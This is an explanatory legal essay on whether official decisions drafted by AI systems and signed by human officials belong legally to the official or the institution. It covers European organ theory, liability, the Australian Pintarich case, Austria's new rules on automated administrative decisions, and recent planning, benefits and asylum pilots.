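# Who is the author of an official decision that an AI drafts and a human signs?

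## Who decides when an AI drafts and a human signs

Public authorities, courts and arbitral tribunals issue binding acts, which are decisions that change someone's legal position. When a council refuses a building permit, the owner may not build. A judgment can oblige one person to pay another, and so can an arbitral award if both agreed to take their dispute to a private tribunal. A regulation is also a binding act, and it changes the legal position of everyone it covers. Advice from these bodies doesn't change anyone's legal position, even when it is firm.

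The person who signs a binding decision often did not write it. Clerks draft for judges, and junior officials draft for senior ones. Since about 2023, officials have also begun to use large language models, which are AI systems that generate text from patterns learned from large collections of writing. Some of these systems now produce the whole draft, including the reasons. A human signer then approves the draft, and it goes out in the signer's name or on the signer's authority. The signer may have rewritten every sentence or read none of them, which raises the question of whose decision it is.

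Part of the answer depends on competence, the legal power to make a given kind of decision. Legislation usually gives this power to an office or a body, and whoever holds the office exercises it while they hold it. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. Software holds no office, and even where the law lets a machine produce a decision with no human involved, the competence stays with the authority that runs it. Germany has allowed such decisions since 2017, but only where the authority has no discretion, as Ferrari Zumbini notes in a comparison of several legal systems, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026). Austria legislated on automated decisions in 2026. Ferrari Zumbini uses "binding act" in a narrower sense, for decisions in which the law leaves the authority no choice, and argues that the old contrast between binding and discretionary acts no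 longer fits. Ferrari Zumbini proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid instead. A decision that an AI drafts and a human signs is a hybrid.

### The stages of a decision

An application to extend a house shows the usual stages. An officer first establishes the facts, including what the owner wants to build, how close it would stand to the boundary and what the neighbours wrote. The officer then finds the law that applies, which in England includes the council's own planning policies and any protection for historic buildings or trees. Next, the officer evaluates the application by applying the rules to the facts and, where the rules leave room, weighing considerations against each other, such as the benefit of a larger home and a neighbour's loss of light. The officer writes down the reasons, and somebody with the legal authority to decide approves the decision. The council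 then notifies the applicant, which is usually when the decision takes effect and the time to appeal starts to run.

Real cases are less orderly than this. Some require almost no evaluation, as when the only question is whether an income is above or below the limit. In harder cases, the officer starts to write the reasons, finds that they do not hold up, and goes back to the file. Writing is one way an officer tests a judgment, and an officer who receives a complete draft loses that chance to test it.

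### What AI systems now do

Much of the current use of AI is peripheral to drafting and signing decisions. Fantoni and Rallo (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale nel settore pubblico*, studied 21 Italian administrations between February 2025 and April 2026 and found a clear split between pioneers and bodies that were still exploring. Earlier surveys that they cite found public bodies using generative AI mainly to help write, summarise, translate and search documents. In the courts, the World Bank's *Global Program on GovTech & Public Sector Innovation* describes a tool at the Court of Justice of Pernambuco, in Brazil, that checks filings for signs of abusive mass litigation. Its reports help judges and clerks prioritise cases, which the judges still decide. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, reports that two German states are developing a language model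 for their courts and that a Colombian judge used ChatGPT in a ruling as early as 2023.

The English planning system has gone much further along the sequence. Since May 2026 the councils of Barnet, Camden and Dorset have been testing a tool for householder applications, such as extensions and loft conversions, which make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications in England each year. In *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), the government promises that a qualified planning officer will review and approve every assessment. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, describe the tool from the perspective of Google DeepMind, one of the companies building it. The tool extracts the key information about the site, flags gaps in the data and finds the relevant policies. It then makes a first assessment of whether the proposal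 complies, with citations for the officer to verify, summarises the letters from neighbours and drafts the final report, "including the rationale and proposed conditions". The officer can edit the reasoning and approves or rejects the application. By October the tool was called PlanAssist, and Larter and Thacker reported in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026) that it cut assessment time by up to 58%. In November Blake (2026) reported in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* that 12 more councils would receive it.

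The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which pays for the tool, describes the division of labour differently. *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG, 2026) says that the tool takes over administrative work, while the balancing of competing considerations "remains with the officer". This is hard to reconcile with the builders' list, because a rationale explains how considerations were weighed, and a condition on a permit usually results from that weighing. The two accounts are compatible only if officers redo the weighing when they receive the draft, as some surely do. But a 58% cut could come entirely from faster searching or partly from less thinking, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. MHCLG also has a long-term goal of near-instant processing for routine decisions, which would leave officers very little time to weigh anything.

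Nevada's unemployment appeals come closer to adjudication. A person denied unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, who hears the case and issues a written decision. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a process in which the hearing takes place by video and the transcript goes into a Google system. The system compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify. A human still conducts the hearing, but the system does the legal research, evaluates the case and produces the first version of the outcome. In tests on old appeals, The Nevada Independent reported, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents in the appeal. The agency's director said that it had fixed both faults. The contract required a 90 percent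 success rate, meaning that state workers had to judge the decision correct nine times out of ten, Carson Now explained. Poor accuracy delayed the project, but by March 2026 the agency was rolling the tool out, for a total of $2.6 million, according to AP (2026).

The plans are larger for general rules, which are also binding acts. Ascher (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that officials at the US Department of Transportation believe Google's Gemini model can take over "80% to 90%" of the work of writing federal regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) attributes the appeal of such plans to the administration's attempt to rescind a great many rules while cutting its workforce.

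Other authorities have tried to limit AI to one stage of a case. At the Norwegian Immigration Appeals Board (UNE), up to 20 experienced case officers may use Microsoft's Copilot Chat in 2026 to draft the background of a case, but not to assess the case against the law. The British Home Office limits one of its asylum tools to summarising interview transcripts. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers must still read all the evidence.

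Drawing a line between facts and law protects the decision less than it seems to, because whoever describes the facts also chooses which ones to include. In the pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary before any decision-maker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* objects that a tool which generates new text can leave out a fact that decides a claim. The pilot found no harm of this kind. Reviewers upheld similar shares of the decisions made with and without the tool, though the numbers were small and the faulty summaries had already been removed.

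The Norwegian case officers choose which documents to upload, but an agentic AI system can make that choice itself. Such a system plans and carries out several steps on its own, such as gathering evidence, using tools and writing the result. Typically, a language model is given a goal and runs in a loop, choosing an action such as a query to a public register and using the result to choose the next, until it has enough to produce a draft. Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) began a programme of municipal pilots on 9 March 2026, with tasks that include housing benefit and naturalisation, according to the OECD's entry on the *Agentic AI Hub* (2026). The first round covered nine systems in 20 projects across 19 municipalities, according to the ministry's *Ergebnisbericht Agentic AI Hub*. In Munich's citizenship cases, agents check whether an application is complete, request missing documents on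 their own and prepare the case for the official in charge, according to uniki's *New government design*, a vendor's description that may flatter the product. An official at the end of such a process reviews a file that the system has helped to assemble, as well as any text it has written.

### Four questions in one

The question "Whose decision is an AI-drafted refusal?" can mean any of four things, and the answer is not always the same person.

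People who ask who decides may be asking about attribution, the legal rule that treats an act as the act of a given person or institution. Suppose a retired housing inspector who still has the city's letterhead studies an application carefully and refuses it for excellent reasons. The judgment is the inspector's own, but the law does not treat the refusal as the city's, because the inspector no longer holds the office through which the city acts.

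A person is the author of a decision when it rests on their own judgment and reasons. A mayor who signs two hundred refusals during a meeting without looking at them is not their author in this sense. The refusals are still the city's, and an applicant who contests one will proceed against the city, which cannot use the mayor's inattention as a defense. But the mayor judged none of the cases. If anyone did, it was the clerk who went through the files.

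Answerability means being the person who can properly be asked to justify a decision, and being able to do so. Suppose an official refuses a licence and moves abroad, and a successor has to defend the refusal before a tribunal. The tribunal is right to question the successor, even though the successor never made the judgment and has only the file to go on. But the successor can give a useful answer only if the file is full enough.

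Finally, a decision is valid if it meets the law's requirements and will survive a challenge. Even if an officer reads everything, reaches a considered view, writes the reasons personally and is ready to explain each line, a court may annul the decision because the officer never let the applicant comment on a damaging document. Conversely, in many legal systems a defective decision stands unless somebody challenges it in time, so a refusal that no one thought about can bind an applicant who misses the deadline.

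Official assurances about AI tend to conflate these questions. When MHCLG calls the planning officer "the key decision maker", that is a defensible description of who holds the power to decide. But residents will probably take it as a promise about authorship, that an officer will think about their case, which the signature alone does not guarantee.

### An officer with eighty drafts

The four questions all arise in this invented case. A municipal officer decides applications for housing grants. In a working day of 450 minutes, the officer receives 80 decisions drafted by an AI agent, which leaves about five and a half minutes for each if the officer takes no breaks or telephone calls. For one application, the agent has chosen which records to consult, found the applicant ineligible and written the reasons. The officer approves the draft with a single click, which sends the refusal to the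 applicant.

The pace is plausible. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* reports that officials in Nevada expected the time a referee needs to write a determination to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. Careful reading takes longer. In the Home Office pilot, summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32%, of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that decision-makers who had a summary still spent about 49 minutes on the transcripts of each case. Asylum claims are harder than most grant applications, so the comparison is limited. Accuracy matters as much as time. If the officer's agent only met the minimum accuracy in Nevada's contract, about eight of the day's 80 drafts would be wrong, and nothing would identify them.

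On the face of it, the refusal is the municipality's act, because the officer had the authority to decide and used it. If the applicant demands a justification, the officer can read out the reasons in the draft. Whether those were the officer's own reasons depends on what the officer did in the five and a half minutes before clicking. The log would show the same click for officers who reviewed the draft very differently. One might know the scheme well, check the one figure that determined eligibility and agree with the result. Another might glance at the name and move on. A third might compare every sentence with the records attached to the draft and still not notice that the agent had never opened the one record that showed the applicant to be eligible.

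## How an official's act becomes the act of the state

When the officer with eighty drafts approves a refusal, the refusal binds the municipality. A municipality is a legal person, as are the state and most universities and companies. A legal person can own property, owe money and exercise powers in its own name without being a human being. It has no body or mind, so until recently every decision that the law treated as its own began with a human act. Lawyers therefore need a rule for treating the human's act as the institution's. In much of continental Europe, they still take that rule from the theory of organs, which German jurists developed in the second half of the nineteenth century.

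### Representatives and organs

The simplest rule would be representation. Someone living abroad can authorise a friend to sell their house. The friend bargains with the buyer and signs the contract, and the owner then has to hand over the house. The act is still the friend's, and only its legal effects apply to the owner. Because the friend remains a separate person, the friend's state of mind matters, and the law has to provide for conflicts of interest, such as when the friend wants to buy the house.

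Treating officials as the state's representatives had problems, which Monteduro reviews in *Il funzionario persona e l'organo*, a critical study of the Italian doctrine. Children and people with severe mental illness need representatives because they cannot act for themselves, and the Italian jurist Santi Romano thought it unseemly to liken the sovereign to them. In practice, representation would also have let the state disown officials who exceeded their authority, because representatives are personally responsible for such acts. The citizen would then have had to seek redress from the official.

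Organ theory treats the official as a part through which the state acts, which leaves only two persons, the state and the citizen. The law attributes both the act and its effects to the state. An act that exceeds the organ's competence is still an act of the state, though a defective one. Italian textbooks explain the idea with a handshake. When two people shake hands, we say that the people greeted each other, not that their hands did.

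### What kind of thing an organ is

Otto von Gierke took the comparison with the body seriously. He regarded an association as a real person with a life of its own, which the law recognises but does not invent. In his 1902 inaugural lecture as rector of the University of Berlin, he argued that when an organ acts within its competence, the living whole is acting, as when eyes see or a hand grasps. According to a critic whom Monteduro quotes, some later writers took the comparison so far that they tried to determine the sex of the state. The comparison explains why the official's act is the state's own, but an official, unlike a hand, can think a refusal wrong and sign it anyway.

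Georg Jellinek reached a similar result but relied less on biological analogy, because he treated the state's personality as a legal concept. He held that the state's organs, unlike a guardian who serves a child's interests, do not act for a separate person, because they are the state itself as it expresses its will. It follows that the state has no will apart from what its officials decide in office.

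Hans Kelsen dispensed with the will as well. He identified the state with the legal order, so he did not need to look for a being behind the norms. As Cavallaro quotes him in *Immedesimazione organica e criteri di imputazione della responsabilità*, a human action can be attributed to the state only if a system of norms determines that action in a specific way. Attribution, for Kelsen, is just this relation between an act and the norms that qualify it. An actor who pronounces a couple married on stage may use the same words as a registrar, and only the norms about registrars make the two acts different.

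Kelsen's version is the easiest to apply to software because it makes the fewest assumptions. One has to find out what the norms attribute to the institution and under what conditions, but not whether a language model has a will or is part of a living whole. If the norms attribute to a municipality whatever the competent officer approves, the attribution is complete once the officer approves.

### Organic identification

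Italian lawyers call the link between organ and institution *immedesimazione organica*, or organic identification. It depends on a distinction that Oreste Ranelletti drew in 1909 between a public office and the person who holds it. The office is an abstract unit made up of tasks and powers, and it exists even when vacant. The holder supplies it with will and action, which makes it an organ. The office has no legal existence separate from the state, so a permit remains the state's act after the person who signed it retires.

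The doctrine is less settled on whether any part of the act still belongs to the holder of the office. Angelo Falzea, who wrote about the question from 1939 on, held that an act belongs psychologically only to the human who performed it, since only humans feel, know and want things, and that the law then attributes it to the institution. Massimo Severo Giannini, through whose influence much of Falzea's theory entered administrative law, rejected the psychological part. He held that the law attributes nothing to the holder, and that even the holder's malice counts as the institution's.

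The difference between Giannini's and Falzea's accounts matters when nobody has read the draft. Giannini attributes the act directly to the institution, so the question of who judged the case doesn't arise. Under Falzea's account, one can still ask what the human mind contributed. An officer who clicks without reading has contributed an approval but no evaluation of the applicant's case.

### From a signature to an act of the institution

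Carullo (2021), in *Decisione amministrativa e intelligenza artificiale*, applies the doctrine to AI and reaches a firm conclusion. If the system works correctly and supplies adequate reasons, it matters little whether the human added anything. Once the competent organ signs, the content is inevitably attributable to the administration. Spelled out for the housing officer, the inference runs as follows:

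1. The law gives the municipality the power to decide on housing grants, and gives one of its offices the competence to use that power.
2. The officer holds that office.
3. The officer approved the refusal in the exercise of that competence.
4. The law attributes to the municipality whatever the holder of a competent office approves in this way.
5. It makes no difference to the attribution who or what wrote the text.

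The refusal is therefore the municipality's act.

The statute shows whether the office is competent, and the personnel file shows whether the officer holds it. A retired inspector who still has the city's letterhead no longer holds the office, so his refusal is not the city's, however good his reasons. Approval can be harder to establish. A click is enough if the officer meant to approve the refusal, but a municipality might set up its system to send every refusal unless the officer objects within an hour. An officer who was at lunch during that hour would have approved nothing. Attributing the refusal to the state would then require another premise, for example that the authority's determining influence over the process, which is the test in Austrian law, can replace approval.

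The argument depends mostly on the claim that the origin of the text is irrelevant. Officials have always signed letters that their staff wrote, which supports this claim. Rejecting it would also have a perverse result, because a municipality could escape a bad refusal by proving that its officer had carelessly signed a draft without reading it. Forte argues in *Diritto amministrativo e data science. Appunti di intelligenza amministrativa artificiale (AAI)* that Italian law had moved away from the individual's will well before AI. Jurists came to speak of a "procedural will", which forms through the steps of the procedure, and they judge the validity of an act largely without asking what the official personally wanted.

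But Carullo adds the condition that the authority must have full control of the training data and must also have the source code. This is because a machine-learning system derives its decisions from its training examples, and Carullo thinks of those examples as the authority's own past decisions, which the system in effect applies as precedents to a new case. A general-purpose language model does not meet this condition. Councils testing the planning tool, which Google DeepMind is helping to build, did not choose the texts its language model learned from. Applied strictly, the condition would mean that a refusal drafted with such a model is not the council's act even after an officer signs it, which would leave the applicant with no authority to appeal against.

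Control over how a system was trained can't be a condition of attribution. Authorities rely on reports by outside engineers without controlling how the engineers were taught, and the resulting decisions are still theirs. The condition makes better sense as a test of whose policy a decision carries out. An authority that trains a system on its own decisions has some reason to say that the drafts continue its practice, while one that rents a general model has to check the drafts to establish this. Carullo considers the objection that an outside supplier who writes the rules of a simpler, rule-based program has in substance taken over the decision. He answers that such programs suit only cases in which the law already fixes the outcome, so the supplier has nothing to decide. That answer doesn't apply where an official has discretion.

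The inference therefore holds, but it does not show that anybody at the institution thought about the case. When Franco Gaetano Scoca, whose account of the doctrine now seems to prevail in Italy, describes the institution as the author of the act, he means authorship in a legal sense, which follows from the rule of attribution.

### Three places for the machine

The most conservative way to fit AI into this scheme is to treat it as an instrument of the office-holder. Isaac Martín Delgado, one of the writers Forte discusses, holds that the machine remains a tool of the office-holder, who connects the work to the institution. This description fits a word processor or a calculator, whose user decides what to write or add up, better than it fits an AI agent. An officer who approves a refusal without knowing which records the agent consulted is hardly using it like a calculator. The decision can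 still be attributed to the state, since that requires only the officer's approval, but the word "instrument" suggests a degree of direction that the officer may not have given.

The draft can also count as a preparatory stage of the procedure. Italian law distinguishes the official responsible for a procedure, who gathers the material, from the official who decides, who may be a different person. On this view, an AI draft would have the status of a colleague's proposal. This describes the housing case best, partly because it shows at which stage an error occurred. If the agent never opened the record that proved the applicant eligible, the inquiry was incomplete, and the applicant can challenge the refusal on that ground without showing what the officer was thinking.

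But a stage is preparatory only if another follows it. If the officer does nothing but click, the preparation has in practice become the decision. Forte proposes experiments in "android administration", in which AI prepares the case and a human must understand, evaluate and if necessary correct the result. The experiments are meant partly to find out whether officials become subservient to the system, as other scholars fear, and to train officials for this role.

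Forte's more radical idea is the algorithmic organ, an AI system that could itself be an organ of the institution, with no human in it. Public law already has organs of one person, such as a mayor, and of several, such as a council. Forte sees no great difficulty in attributing the AI system's acts to the institution, because lawyers already use artificial legal devices to give institutions a capacity to act, and have largely stopped caring about the official's personal contribution. Vinicio Brigante objects that full automation breaks the chain of attribution, because the law gives the power to a natural person, who does not act in a fully automated procedure. Brigante also suggests that the law could avoid this problem by allowing the authority that holds the power to use software in exercising it.

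On Kelsen's view, the dispute depends on what the norms provide. A legislature could make an algorithm an organ of the state, and no fact about machines would prevent its output from being attributed to the state. Forte goes further and thinks it is probably enough that the law does not forbid automated decisions. That argument is weaker, because the absence of a prohibition does not by itself create a norm that makes a machine's output the state's act. Forte could reply that the norm already exists, since the law gives the power to the authority and Italy's digital administration code directs authorities to use information technology in organising their work. But a general instruction to use technology is very different from a decision to let software replace an official.

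Forte does not recommend handing the administration over to such organs, and concludes that a human must ultimately take every administrative decision. Systems that cannot explain their results cannot at present produce valid decisions, and even a system that could explain them would have trouble negotiating with applicants or reaching agreement with other authorities. His main objection rests on Article 2 of the Italian Constitution, which protects the human person and which he reads as requiring that AI remain under human oversight. This oversight matters most for what Italian lawyers call the merits of a decision, the choice that the law and the evidence leave open.

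The algorithmic organ is the wrong model for a draft that a human signs. The office already has a holder who has approved the act, so no second organ is needed. Still, if software could be an organ, then being an organ does not require the ability to judge a case, and an organ's approval does not show that anyone judged it.

### Who pays when the draft is wrong

Article 28 of the Italian Constitution makes officials directly liable for acts that violate rights, and extends the civil liability to the state or the public body they work for. Cavallaro explains that most Italian lawyers consider the institution directly liable, jointly with the official, although the word "extends" suggests that the state merely covers someone else's debt. They reason that organic identification makes the act the institution's own. An applicant who suffers loss from an unlawful AI-drafted refusal can therefore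 claim compensation from the municipality, which cannot avoid liability by blaming the officer or the software.

Organic identification is only one way to attribute an official's act to the state, and some jurists think it is the wrong one. Giannini and Scoca applied the doctrine only to legal acts, not to wrongful conduct. Cavallaro finds that it explains liability best where an authority exercises public power, and less well where the authority provides services. In 1979 Italy's highest civil court treated a hospital as bound by a contract with the patient. The doctor was not an organ of the hospital and was liable only under the general law of civil wrongs. Later courts held both hospital and doctor liable on a contractual basis, still without treating the doctor as an organ. In 2019 the highest civil court accepted that direct liability and liability for the acts of another can coexist,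 depending on what the administration was doing.

Damages usually depend on fault as well as unlawfulness. Cavallo Perin (2024), in *La responsabilità della pubblica amministrazione al tempo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, cites a ruling that treats the unlawfulness of a decision as one sign of fault and then requires the authority to prove that its error was excusable, for example because the law was unclear. Benedetta Barmann, whom Forte cites, gives a reason to reject a software error as an excuse: once an administration uses a technology, the technology becomes part of its organisation, and the administration must answer for its proper functioning. Another proposal that Forte cites would drop the fault requirement for electronic procedures and base liability on the risk of using computers. Barmann's argument seems sufficient for most cases, since an authority that chose a tool and told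 its staff to rely on it can hardly treat the tool's mistakes as outside events.

The officer is less protected personally. Under Cavallo Perin's scheme, insurance would cover most ordinary losses, but individuals would remain liable for intentional harm and, if the administration chose, for some gross negligence. Cavallo Perin is interested in AI mainly as a way to predict harmful conduct and set standards for it, and does not discuss AI drafts, but the scheme could apply to the people who approve them. An employer that logs every click could find out how long a careful review takes and treat much faster approvals as negligent. That would be hard to justify if the same employer had assigned the officer eighty cases a day.

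### The official who disappears

Monteduro, who does not discuss AI, objects to organic identification as a whole because he thinks it dissolves the human official into the institution. Romano had written that officials disappear into the institution's gears, and that in the abstract an organ could even be a slave. Monteduro considers this incompatible with a constitution that makes officials personally liable, describes certain responsibilities as their own and requires them to perform public functions with discipline and honour. Under Italian law, officials are also appraised individually, with consequences for their pay and sometimes their jobs, and authorities must account to the public for the results. Romano argued that officials merge with the institution only while they exercise its functions and otherwise remain persons. Monteduro doubts that the law can treat an official as a person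 in relation to the employer but not in relation to citizens, particularly now that citizens have a legal interest in how officials behave.

Giannini gives the best reply. He called the concept of the organ a civil achievement because it prevents public authorities from hiding behind their agents. A citizen who receives an unlawful order needs an opponent who cannot claim that someone else gave it. Monteduro quotes a sceptic who doubts that nineteenth-century states invented the doctrine out of such concern for citizens, but the doctrine can protect citizens whatever those states intended.

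Monteduro accepts the point and tries to keep the protection without making the official disappear. He proposes that the law attribute each act to both the official and the institution, but its effects to the institution alone. Citizens would lose nothing, since they could still challenge the act as the institution's. The attribution to the official would matter for discipline, liability and the official's honour in dealings with citizens. This is persuasive against Gierke and Giannini, who left no room for a second person. It has less force against Kelsen, who never treated attribution as a merger. If attribution is only a relation that norms create, the same act can already be attributed to both the official and the institution for different purposes.

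Under double attribution, a refusal that an AI drafts and an officer signs would legally be the officer's act as well as the municipality's. Monteduro also draws on the work of Guido Sirianni, who reads the constitutional duty of discipline as a requirement of knowledge and skill, qualities that only people can bring to an office. On that reading, an officer who approves drafts unread fails in a duty, because the state entrusted the function to a person so that those qualities would be applied. But this failure does not undo the attribution. If the officer approves one refusal after checking the applicant's records and another after only glancing at the name, both bind the applicants unless someone overturns them, and the municipality must answer for both. Under Monteduro's proposal, both would also be the officer's acts, although the officer judged only one of the cases.

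## Does a binding act need a human act of will?

The doctrine that an official's act is the institution's own assumes that an official has acted. That assumption fails if an authority removes the human from the process, and it becomes doubtful if the human clicks without thinking. Two courts have ruled on whether a decision can exist in law when nobody mentally reached it. Austria's Constitutional Court held in 1987 that it could, but the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia held in 2018 that it could not, at least under the tax legislation before it. The Austrian court considered only what the constitution required, and Austria's ordinary legislation required more, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

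### The tax letter that nobody checked

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest for late payment. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a system that produces standard letters. The resulting letter said that the office would accept about $839,000, including the interest, by the end of January 2015. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid on time. The office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

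In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest. The letter therefore expressed no conclusion, and Pintarich had no waiver to rely on.

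Kerr, the third judge, dissented. He pointed out that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how authorities actually make decisions. He also objected that the majority's rule would let an authority send a citizen something that has every appearance of a decision, then disown it later by giving evidence of what its officer was thinking.

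Kerr's second point is the stronger one. Requiring human thought allowed the tax office to avoid being bound by its own letter, even though the requirement sounds like a protection for citizens. Similarly, if the housing officer with eighty drafts approves a grant without reading it, the municipality could argue months later that nobody had made a decision and ask for the money back. The majority's reasoning does not settle that case, because the tax officer had not thought about the interest at all, while the housing officer at least accepts an outcome by clicking. The court did not have to say how little thought is enough. Whatever the threshold, an applicant could not tell from the letter whether the officer had met it.

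Australia's parliament can dispense with the mental process, and has done so for some decisions. Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions "under the Minister's control", and treats each one as the minister's own. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, then the federal government's advisory body on administrative law, had recommended that any system that makes decisions, rather than helping an official make them, should have a basis in legislation. Naming the minister settles attribution by giving the applicant a human decision-maker to proceed against, but it does not make the minister the author of a visa decision that the minister has never seen. It also does not help with a draft that awaits a signature, because the program has not made the decision and the officer still has to reach a conclusion.

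### What the Austrian court required

Section 18 of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG), which governs most proceedings before Austrian authorities, requires an authorised official to approve every written decision (JUSLINE, *§ 18 AVG Erledigungen*). The government's notes to its 2026 reform bill describe this approval as an act of will in the individual case, which only a human can perform (Parlament Österreich, *Erläuterungen*). If nobody approves a decision, it does not come into existence. Austrian statute law has long been close to the majority in *Pintarich* on this point.

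Two rulings show that the constitution is less strict. In 1980 (VfSlg. 8844) the Constitutional Court held that a computer's output can be traced to the will of the authority with the power to decide if either an official approves the printout or the authority approves the program beforehand and the program leaves its operators nothing to decide. Approving the program beforehand was enough even if it asked operators for information as it ran, as long as the rules fully determined what they had to enter. The court presumed that operators would do their duty, and on that presumption they added no will of their own to the decision.

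The reasoning depends on a program's rules settling every case in advance, as they did in the programs of the time. Suppose a benefit is 200 euros a month for each child and the program multiplies the number of children by 200. An official who approves the program has in effect approved 600 euros a month for every family with three children, including families that have not yet applied, so approving each case individually would add nothing.

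In 1987 (VfSlg. 11.590) the court went further and upheld legislation on what it called computer decisions. It held that the constitution does not require a decision to have a signature, name an official, or even originate in a particular person's mind. The court was concerned with legal protection. If an authority's output settles someone's rights, the legislature may not deny it the status of a decision, because the person affected could then have nothing to challenge, a concern Kerr also raised in 2018.

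The text still had to show clearly which authority was responsible, and that authority had to have actually brought about the decision. It would be unconstitutional for another body to produce a decision and send it out in the authority's name. The court therefore required that an authority answerable for a decision be able, in practice, to exert a decisive influence on the automated process.

The judges seem to have feared that power would shift to the people who ran the computers. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court confirmed in 2006 that outsiders may write the program. The competent authority, or a contractor working for it, only had to enter the facts and control the program that applied the law to them. In all three rulings, the alternative to the authority's will was the will of other people, and none of the judges had to consider a program whose results nobody had determined in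 advance.

### Section 18a

The new section 18a of the AVG makes determining influence a statutory test. The National Council, the lower house, passed it on 23 September 2026 with the votes of the three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The Federal Council, the upper house, approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). It takes effect at the end of the day on which the law is promulgated.

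The section does not automate anything by itself. Under the bill, Parlament Österreich's *Regierungsvorlage*, the highest authority responsible for a subject first has to issue a regulation that lists the matters in which fully automated decisions are allowed. If it issues none, the authority that handles the cases may do so. Each matter must be suitable, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of the technology. The authority must then secure its determining influence by technical and organisational measures, and the bill names four as a minimum:

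1. The authority must be able to trace sufficiently how the system works.
2. A competent authority must test the system before use and document the test.
3. The authority must be able to intervene in the process.
4. Continuing checks must ensure that the decisions are lawful, and must let the authority correct those that are not.

The authority must also publish a list of the matters it automates, and each decision must carry the authority's electronic seal and a statement that it is fully automated. The notes describe a plain-language summary with each decision, but the bill's text does not require one.

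Anyone who receives such a decision can object within two weeks. They need not give reasons, and the objection cancels the decision even if it was lawful. A human official must then approve a new decision, which the applicant can challenge in an administrative court. This right is generous for an administrative appeal, and the government designed it partly to satisfy the European Union's data protection rules on automated decisions. But the bill does not prohibit the official from asking the same system for a draft, so the applicant gets a human's judgment only if the official looks at the case afresh.

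The consequences of a breach depend on which requirement is breached. If no regulation covers the matter, or the electronic seal is missing, no decision exists. If one of the four safeguards is missing, the decision exists but is unlawful, and it becomes final unless someone objects in time. A refusal could therefore bind an applicant even though the authority lacked determining influence over it. In 1987 the court presented that influence as necessary for attributing a decision to an authority. Under the bill, it is one of several conditions of validity, and applicants can no longer enforce it after two weeks.

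This is sensible because few applicants could know whether a test phase was properly documented. If a gap in the documents made a decision void, thousands of people might discover years later that their grants had never existed. Pintarich was in much the same position. But the safeguards then depend largely on the authority's own diligence, since applicants who are content with the result will not object, and those who are unhappy can object without mentioning the safeguards.

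### The draft that an official only clicks through

Section 18a covers decisions that no official examines and confirms before they go out. According to the notes, it still applies if there are random checks or if an official started the process by entering data. If a system drafts the decision and an official comprehensively reviews the content and confirms it by an act of will, the old rule in section 18 applies instead.

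Neither description covers the housing officer who confirms a draft without reviewing it. One could argue that the refusal is fully automated, because no human examined its content. The municipality would then need a regulation that allows automation, along with the safeguards and the label. One could also argue that an authorised official's click is an approval, whatever the official was thinking, and that section 18 requires nothing more. The bill's text favours the second reading, since only the notes mention a comprehensive review.

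If the second reading is right, applicants are worst off when an officer approves the machine's refusal without reviewing it, a case that falls between the two the law describes. They get neither a careful officer's judgment nor the safeguards that apply when the machine issues a refusal alone, which are a test phase, a label and the right to demand a human decision without giving reasons. An authority under pressure might prefer this arrangement, because one click per case lets it avoid the regulation, documentation and objections that come with full automation. A court could close the gap by treating a confirmation without any review as no approval, but favourable decisions would then have no effect either, which is the difficulty in *Pintarich*.

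The bill also makes it harder to find out which human approved a decision. Until now, section 18 has required every written copy of a decision to name the official who approved it. The bill drops that requirement for printouts of decisions with an electronic seal, in line with earlier rulings of the Supreme Administrative Court. According to the notes, the name is constitutionally unnecessary and serves no particular procedural purpose, since the seal already identifies the authority. That is correct for attribution, but a named officer has a personal reason to read a draft before approving it, and an applicant who knows the name can ask that officer what they thought. By contrast, an administrative court's decision must still show who decided, because a party has a right to the judge designated by the court's allocation of cases.

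### Can an authority have determining influence over a language model?

For a program that follows fixed rules, the notes apply the same reasoning as in 1980. The head of an authority approves the system and the rules fix each result in advance, so every decision can be traced to the authority's will. The notes concede that this reasoning does not simply carry over to machine learning. Nobody can tell from a trained model itself what it will produce for a given application, and factors that the statute does not mention may influence the result unnoticed.

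Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026), in *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, a submission for the Austrian digital rights organisation epicenter.works, argue instead that language models differ because they work with probabilities and can give different answers to the same input. This matters for equal treatment, because two identical applicants could receive different decisions. Operators can largely suppress the variation by making the model always choose the most probable continuation, but the problem of control would remain, because the model could still repeat a mistake. An official can check a fixed program by comparing its rules with the statute, but a language model has no such list of rules, so the authority has to run it on cases and look at the results.

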